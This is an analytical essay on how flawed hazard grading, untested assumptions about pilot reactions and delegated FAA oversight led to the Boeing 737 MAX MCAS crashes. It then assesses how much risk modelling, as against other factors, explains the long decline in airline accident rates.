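Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. After the second MCAS activation, the crew apparently used the cutout switches too. But the stabiliser was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. They could have moved the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases. About half a minute before the crash they seem to have reconnected the motor, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

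### The severity grade

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to occur up to once per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

The grade depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing expected them to notice the nose dropping, the heavier control column or the movement of the stabiliser's hand wheel, and then level the aircraft with the column or the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault with an established procedure, and use the cutout switches.

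Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond to the fault, one to recognise it and three to react. In that time the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced these times to FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which fault is coming, and found no studies that supported them. In a NASA study, airline pilots had taken substantially longer to react, even to events they expected.

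Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. Michael Teal, the aircraft's chief project engineer, told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That is true, but the test cast doubt on whether they would intervene in time.

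Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would fully reverse each before the next. If MCAS instead moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reversed only 2 degrees, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, the same as after a single activation that they did not correct at all.

### Why correct arithmetic could not help

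The grade determined how reliable the rest of the design had to be. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sensor falsely indicates a steep angle once in 300,000 flight hours. If the failure is graded major, one sensor fails only a third as often as the limit allows, so an engineer who calculates correctly has no reason to add a second. If it is graded catastrophic, the same sensor fails more than 3,000 times as often as the limit allows, and the fail-safe principle would also rule out relying on one sensor, however rarely it failed.

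The aircraft already carried the second sensor. If MCAS had compared the two and switched itself off when they disagreed, it would have acted on a false reading only if both sensors were wrong at once. With the invented failure rate, that would happen in about one flight hour in 90 billion if the sensors failed independently.

Boeing disputed that MCAS had a single point of failure. In November 2018 one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the trained pilot was part of the system. Counting the pilot as a backup is reasonable only if pilots rarely fail in that role. With the hypothetical sensor, keeping crashes below one per billion hours would require that no more than about one crew in 3,300 fail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's design instructions called for eliminating a hazard, or adding design features or warnings, before relying on pilots.

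The calculation for a more serious MCAS failure, graded "hazardous", had a different flaw. The limit for such a failure was one in 10 million per hour. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant range of conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The reviewers said that the FAA had published the one in 1,000 figure to help choose flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

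Boeing's engineers did not analyse a false reading from one sensor alone, partly because they had already studied a worse case, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. They had rated that combination as catastrophic but extremely improbable. With MCAS installed, one false reading could also cause a crash, and it was far more likely than the double failure. The sensors had not changed from the previous 737, and the rules for modified aircraft focused on new parts and whatever those parts affected. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover existing parts that can affect a new one.

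### The alerts missing from the tests

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots had no shaking control column and no warnings about airspeed or altitude. The crews of all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights had those distractions, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

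Boeing had also asked the FAA to excuse the 737 MAX from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts. In slides included in a hearing record published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), Boeing acknowledged that the 737 could not suppress secondary alerts produced by a common cause. It argued that complying would reduce hazards only minimally, and that different alerts on old and new 737s would confuse the more than 75,000 pilots trained on the existing system. The concern about confusion was reasonable, but Boeing also relied on the 737's long service history, which could not show how pilots would cope with false alerts and MCAS together.

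### What the FAA knew, and what it delegated

FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread its description across several documents, many of them revisions of papers on the previous 737. The main safety assessment covered only the earlier, high-speed version. After the 2016 change, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator and kept the same hazard grade, according to the NTSB. Courthouse News reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA engineers responsible for certification about the changes to MCAS, although FAA flight-test staff knew. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS assessments until after the first crash.

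Pilots knew even less about MCAS. A draft of the operating manual described the system, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need did not fully understand the system either.

Part of the explanation is that Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Regulators around the world delegate this way because manufacturers have more specialists. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the aircraft's certification plans, and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

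The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered delegation safe with adequate oversight, but believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. It also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to resolve problems internally before involving FAA experts. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to HSToday.

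### The risk calculation after the first crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on a false sensor reading to the flight manual. In the order, the FAA warned of a possible "impact with terrain" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The FAA had also decided that MCAS needed a redesign, and expected Boeing to finish it by July 2019.

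On 3 December FAA staff estimated the risk with the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which the FAA uses to judge how quickly airlines and manufacturers must correct an unsafe condition. Staff assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation, and that the fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft. They estimated that, even with the new instructions, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life if nobody fixed MCAS, killing over 2,900 people.

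If each of those aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the rate would be

15 ÷ (4,800 × 3,000 × 30) ≈ 0.000000035 per flight hour

or about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. With one crew in 100 failing, it implies an unwanted activation about once in 290,000 hours, which would still meet the limit for a major failure. A single set of assumptions could therefore satisfy the grade Boeing had chosen and predict a crash every two years.

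The FAA did not decide to accept 15 crashes, because it expected to have the redesign within months. The relevant risk was that of another crash before then. Boeing was still delivering aircraft, and had delivered 387 by March 2019. If an average of 400 flew during the seven months to July, they would accumulate about 700,000 flight hours. The chance of a crash in that time depends heavily on the pilots:

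| Share of crews who fail to respond correctly | Chance of another crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as the FAA assumed | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% |

The FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail already looked optimistic in December. Two Lion Air crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts was about 2%. The FAA could reply that neither crew had received its new instructions, but instructions do not always work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave an earlier example. After a 2005 crash, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a particular horn sounded. An FAA inspector later watched an airline crew hear the horn and leave their masks off.

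The FAA has a guideline for how much risk it will tolerate while waiting for a repair. The reviewers did not report whether the December estimate met it, but they recommended cutting the guideline to 10–25% of its normal value after a fatal crash, since a second crash from the same cause does much more harm than the first. The estimate would have been unreliable even if it met the guideline, because one poorly supported number largely determined the result, as at Davis-Besse.

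The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator afterwards, told Congress that the agency had not known the crash's root cause at the time. He later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate but believed staff had used the process correctly. He defended the decision by saying that aircraft designers rely on pilots "to do certain things".

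The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the inspector general found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its staff. The same review found that the FAA's guidance on risk estimates was more than a decade old and that it lacked measured data on human performance. A National Academy of Sciences report, ordered by Congress, made 13 recommendations and criticised how little of the method the public could see, according to FLYING.

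### A compliant aircraft

In December 2018 Boeing reviewed its own work on MCAS for the FAA. It acknowledged that it had not analysed a false reading from one sensor and had not updated part of the assessment after changing the design, but it concluded that it had broken no rules. The FAA's own review in early 2019 also found no violations. The NTSB agreed that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, however, argued that the rules were at fault if an aircraft that met them could crash twice in five months.

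In its guidance, the FAA permitted the assumptions but also expected manufacturers to design systems that minimise crew errors, and Boeing was free to follow up its 2012 simulator test. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required Boeing to fix both the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activations (FAA, 2021).

### The 2020 certification law

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to review every case where they had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly, and to consider all the alerts that could accompany that failure. This applied to existing airliners as well as the 737 MAX. The NTSB also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

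Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Congress told the agency to re-examine its assumptions about human factors and allowed larger penalties for manufacturers.

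These changes have taken years to put into practice. In February 2021 the inspector general made 14 further recommendations. He found that the FAA still did not ensure proper oversight of the most critical aircraft systems, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations and promised to complete them by 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Boeing said it had already carried out several that concerned it. For major projects, the FAA now also uses panels of experts to check whether its specialists have reviewed all the important issues. It used one for the 737 MAX redesign and another for the Boeing 777X, according to Union College.

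In its 2024 guidance on system safety, the FAA still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly, but expects them to test that assumption. Such tests help only if the manufacturer does not influence the result. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was recertifying the 737 MAX.

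## How much risk modelling contributed to aviation safety

Flying became about 39 times safer for passengers between the 1970s and the early 2020s. Better safety assessment of aircraft systems can explain only a small part of the early improvement, because those systems caused only about a tenth of severe accidents. Later progress would have stalled if the systems had not also become more reliable, but whether risk calculations made them more reliable is disputed.

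### The long record

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures safety in deaths per passenger boarding, because this tells travellers their chance of dying on a flight. He and Jan Reig Torra published worldwide figures in 2024, which MIT News' *Study* lists:

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
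| 1968 to 1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978 to 1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988 to 1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998 to 2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008 to 2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018 to 2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The figures include deaths from deliberate attacks, which aircraft safety assessments are not designed to prevent.

Accidents per flight have also fallen. Airbus' *Hull Losses* shows that the rate of accidents that destroyed airliners or damaged them beyond repair peaked in the 1960s. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

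Results for a single year are much less informative. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and IATA disagree about whether fatal accidents became more common in 2025. ICAO counted four, or 0.11 per million departures, down from ten in 2024. IATA counted eight, or about 0.21 per million flights, up from seven. They define accidents differently, and ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights. IATA's count averaged six a year from 2021 to 2025. If that were the true average, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in four.

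Both organisations reported more deaths in 2025 than in 2024. Two accidents, an Air India crash and the collision near Washington, caused 77% of the on-board deaths that IATA counted. Full-year figures for 2026 are not yet available.

### How much of the fall came before the modelling

Most of the fall in deaths per boarding came before airlines had to have safety management systems. Of the total reduction since 1968–1977, 89% had happened by 1998–2007. ICAO required airlines to adopt these systems only from January 2009, and its 2013 standard brought the existing rules together. In 1998, a National Academies committee was still urging the FAA to work with manufacturers and airlines on a proactive process for collecting data, analysing risks and acting on them.

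The risk fell slightly faster afterwards. It declined by about 6.6% a year between the first period and 1998–2007, and by about 8.9% a year between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022. The faster decline is consistent with safety management systems having helped. The largest improvement came in 2008–2017, and the international requirement applied for most of that decade. But some countries, including the United States, were years late in applying it to their airlines, so its start date is a poor guide to when the systems came into use.

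Barnett (2019) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 95%, from one in 2.9 million in 1994 to 1996 to one in 56.1 million in 2007 to 2015. This fall came before the FAA required airlines to have safety management systems, which it did in 2018. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) operated for most of this period, and the fall is larger than the 83% fall credited to CAST. However, the FAA had chosen 1994 to 1996 as its baseline after several major crashes, so part of the fall was probably a return to a more typical level.

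Some of the improvement also came before numerical certification targets were widespread. The FAA published its probability limits in 1982, and airlines keep aircraft for decades, so most airliners flying between 1978 and 1987 had been designed before the limits. Yet passengers' risk in those years was half that of the previous decade. Manufacturers had used similar methods on a few newer types, such as the DC-10, before 1982, so numerical targets may already have had some effect.

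Two decades after the FAA published the limits, some experts thought progress was stalling. The FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002) found that improvement had slowed, and *Planning for super safety* described the accident rate as nearly constant. But Barnett and Reig Torra's figures show that the risk per boarding halved again from 1988–1997 to 1998–2007.

### Other reasons for the improvement

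#### Engines and aircraft generations

Jet engines are far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, so engine failure became a much rarer cause of accidents. But Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents 1958-2025* covers only jets and still shows a steep fall in the accident rate after the 1960s, which the replacement of piston engines cannot explain.

Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal losses of control are 91% rarer in fourth-generation jets, which began with the A320 in 1988, than in third-generation ones. Airbus credits this improvement to flight-envelope protection, in which computers stop the pilots from exceeding safe limits, for example by flying so slowly that the wing stalls. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss of control in the last ten years.

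Airbus sells these aircraft, so it has an interest in crediting their technology. The comparison also reflects differences besides design, because newer aircraft did more of their flying in years when training was better, and they may belong to richer airlines. A fairer test would compare both generations at the same airlines in the same years. Still, flight-envelope protection acts directly on this type of accident, so it probably explains a good part of this large difference.

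#### Warning equipment and navigation

Barnett lists collision-avoidance systems among the likely reasons for the improvement. Terrain warnings probably helped too. In 2025, ICAO recorded only one accident in which a working aircraft flew into terrain, though it caused more than 10% of the year's deaths.

Satellite navigation has also made it easier for crews to know where they are, and modern terrain warning systems use the aircraft's position to check a map of the ground ahead. But relying on satellite signals creates a new risk. IATA reports that jamming of these signals rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and that spoofing, in which false signals give an aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193%.

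#### Crews and investigators

Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Airlines also began training junior crew members to challenge a captain's mistakes. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) credits this training, along with learning from errors and clear cockpit design, more than strict oversight. The explanation is plausible because a co-pilot who is afraid to speak up is a poor backup. In 2000 *Planning for super safety* identified crew management as the most pressing weakness in how the fail-safe principle was applied. But nobody has measured how much of the long-run improvement in safety came from crew training.

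The contribution of accident investigators is easier to trace in individual cases than in total. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954, investigators found that metal fatigue had caused cracks around openings in the cabin, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. The NTSB issued 131 safety recommendations across all forms of transport in 2025. Its chair acknowledged in the agency's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that its full effect is hard to quantify, because success means an accident does not happen.

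### Which of these improvements came from risk models

CAST's model helped to spread safety improvements that were already known. Accidents had prompted several of them before anyone ranked them with a model. The FAA required ground-proximity warnings after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, and Congress required collision-avoidance systems after an airliner and a small aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. CAST later gave high scores to terrain warnings, stall training and flight-envelope protection, but the A320 had been flying with flight-envelope protection for nine years before CAST was founded.

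Design assessment deserves more credit for allowing manufacturers to use complex systems safely. A failure of the computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces can destroy the aircraft, so manufacturers had to show regulators that such a failure was extremely improbable. Automatic landing is the clearest example, because engineers used the numerical target to work out whether two autopilots were enough. For flights over oceans, the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to make engines more reliable.

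By a rough calculation, safer aircraft systems could account for only a small part of the 97% fall in passengers' risk. British regulators estimated during the Concorde programme that systems caused about a tenth of severe accidents. If better design had prevented all of those accidents and nothing else had changed, the risk would have fallen by about 10%.

The tenth becomes more important as other risks shrink. Suppose that the risk from systems had stayed the same while every other risk fell 39-fold. The total, as a share of the original risk, would be:

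0.1 + (0.9 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.12

That is only an eightfold improvement. For the total to fall 39-fold, the risk from systems must have fallen at least fourfold, even if systems caused every remaining death. The estimate is crude because it combines a share of accidents with a risk of death, and the original tenth was a round figure. It also does not show whether systems became safer because of calculated probabilities, the fail-safe principle or lessons from crashes.

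### Downer's argument about stable designs

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer argues that experience made airliners reliable and that calculation could not have established their reliability. He developed the argument in a book, *Rational Accidents* (2023).

Downer points out that nobody can test a system for a billion hours. Engineers instead test its parts and combine the results in a model, so the tests and the model must match real flying almost perfectly. His example is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into an engine running at full power. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many to fire and at what speed. Such doubts hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in 10,000 hours, but when the target is one failure in a billion hours, a small mismatch between the test and reality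 can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as their makers predicted. Downer attributes this to how little their designs change. Manufacturers have spent about 70 years refining the same basic aircraft, investigating its failures and correcting them. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. In his view, regulators officially rely on tests and models, but they are really predicting that a new airliner will perform much like the last one.

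Concorde is his main exception. It was a radically new design, and engineers developed much of the numerical method for it. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, compared with IATA's average of one in 3.5 million for all airliners in 2012 to 2016. Because Concorde's rate is based on a single crash, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, but even one in 2 million is worse than the later average.

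Downer concludes that the success of airliners is no reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear reactors. There are too few reactors, and their designs vary too much, for experience to correct the estimates in the same way.

The argument is convincing about what calculation can prove, but it has two weaknesses. First, service experience has not confirmed the one-in-a-billion figure for individual failures either, because even the 293 million flights by fourth-generation aircraft are too few. Second, Downer writes that military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, so military use could reveal unexpected faults in electronic controls but could not show that the controls were reliable enough for passengers. Engineers still had to design the backups and look for shared causes of failure before the first airline flight, and safety assessment is the method for doing that.

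Downer accepts part of this reply. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he calls rigorous analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital", but argues that they stop being useful long before an aircraft reaches the reliability airlines need. On this view, engineers calculate what they can and learn the rest from failures.

### Four crashes and the assessments behind them

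To show that assessment prevents accidents, one would need to count the design faults that engineers removed before service, and nobody has published such a count. Evidence on what assessments missed is easier to find. NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) examined four crashes that caused about 60% of US airline deaths between 1994 and 2001, excluding the attacks of 11 September:

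| Flight | Deaths | What failed | What the original safety analysis missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAir 427, 1994 | 132 | A valve jammed and most likely moved the rudder the wrong way | At low speed, the pilots could not counter a fully deflected rudder |
| TWA 800, 1996 | 230 | Vapour in a fuel tank exploded | Engineers could not foresee and remove every source of ignition |
| Alaska Airlines 261, 2000 | 88 | Worn threads gave way in the mechanism that tilts the stabiliser | Wear could strip all the threads at once |
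| American Airlines 587, 2001 | 265 | The tail fin broke off after a pilot moved the rudder back and forth | Pilots might overuse very sensitive rudder pedals |

Four crashes are a small sample, and poor maintenance or a pilot's actions contributed to two of them. But the high share of deaths fits the calculation above, in which system failures account for more of the risk as other accidents become rarer.

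In the USAir case, FAA staff had asked in 1965, almost 30 years before the crash, whether the rudder of the new Boeing 737 had enough backup. Boeing replied that the rudder's control valve would still work if one of its two sliding parts jammed, and that the pilots could always overcome the rudder with the ailerons, the panels that roll the aircraft. Tests in 1995 showed that the ailerons could not do this below 187 knots (346 km/h) with the flaps slightly extended. A team from government and industry then analysed the whole rudder system and found several further ways it could fail. In 2002 the FAA ordered a new design. The analysis supports the case for assessment because it found faults that experience had not yet fully exposed, but it took a crash to prompt it.

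The Alaska Airlines crash exposed a gap between structural analysis and system safety assessment. The FAA treated the worn nut as part of the aircraft's structure, so its rules did not require a system safety assessment of it. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996, Alaska Airlines greased it about every 2,500 hours, with the FAA's approval.

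After the TWA explosion, Boeing produced a fault tree for the fuel tank at the investigators' request. The NTSB and NASA found that some of its failure rates were too low, which made the result too optimistic. The NTSB worried that the FAA had accepted similar errors in other certification work.

The NTSB nevertheless called safety assessment an effective way to identify critical systems, and wrote that FAA certification had "contributed significantly" to safety. It could not test this statistically because many investigators had not recorded the necessary information about the 55 accidents since 1962 that its staff had listed as possibly involving certification. The NTSB also chose the four accidents it studied because critical systems had failed, so they cannot show how many failures assessment prevented.

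Three of the four crashes are weaker evidence against the numerical method than they first appear, because the aircraft designs predate the general criteria for system safety that the FAA set in 1970. The 737, the 747 and the DC-9, from which the Alaska Airlines aircraft descended, all received their original certificates in the 1960s. These crashes also show a drawback of the stability that Downer praises, because later versions of the 737 and DC-9 inherited weaknesses from the originals. The 737 MAX had a similar problem, since its new software relied on an old sensor.

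In 2006 the NTSB recommended that safety assessments cover structural failures and human error, and that manufacturers and airlines keep checking the assessments' assumptions throughout an aircraft's life. It cited nuclear PRAs as a precedent for estimating human error. The FAA still considers such estimates infeasible for pilots.

### Similar rules, different accident rates

Airlines around the world fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and ICAO sets minimum standards for all its member states, but safety still differs greatly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups and found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the third group as in the first in 2018 to 2022. The first two groups each had about one death in 80 million boardings, which puts the third at about one in 2.2 million. They formed the groups partly from past safety records,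 which probably exaggerates the gap, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. Models used to certify an aircraft cannot explain why the same type is safer in one country than in another.

Regional figures from IATA allow a comparison of jets alone, which avoids the higher accident rate of propeller aircraft:

| Region | Jet accidents per million flights, 2021 to 2025 | Accident reports completed, 2019 to 2023 |
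|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.37 | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.25 | 60% |
| North America | 1.21 | 78% |
| Europe | 1.16 | 75% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.00 | 68% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.85 | 67% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 0.77 | 81% |
| North Asia | 0.14 | 67% |

Most of these accidents killed nobody. Africa stands out on both measures, which suggests that its governments lack the means to prevent or investigate accidents. Among the other regions, those that complete more reports do not tend to have fewer accidents, so investigation alone does not explain the differences.

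ICAO's audits suggest that enforcement is a weak point. Countries scored 69% on average for safety oversight in 2025, and the weakest areas were fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. A government can adopt the international rule on safety management systems and still have too few inspectors to check whether airlines follow it. Funding also affects safety at airports. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones.

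Accident rates differ between airlines as well as between countries. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. This gap does not show that auditing made them safer, because well-managed airlines may be more likely to seek the audit, and IATA both runs it and benefits from a good result.

According to MIT News, deaths per boarding also fell by about half in the latest period in the third group, the countries with weaker safety records. Better aircraft and lessons from other countries' accidents may therefore help even where oversight is weak.
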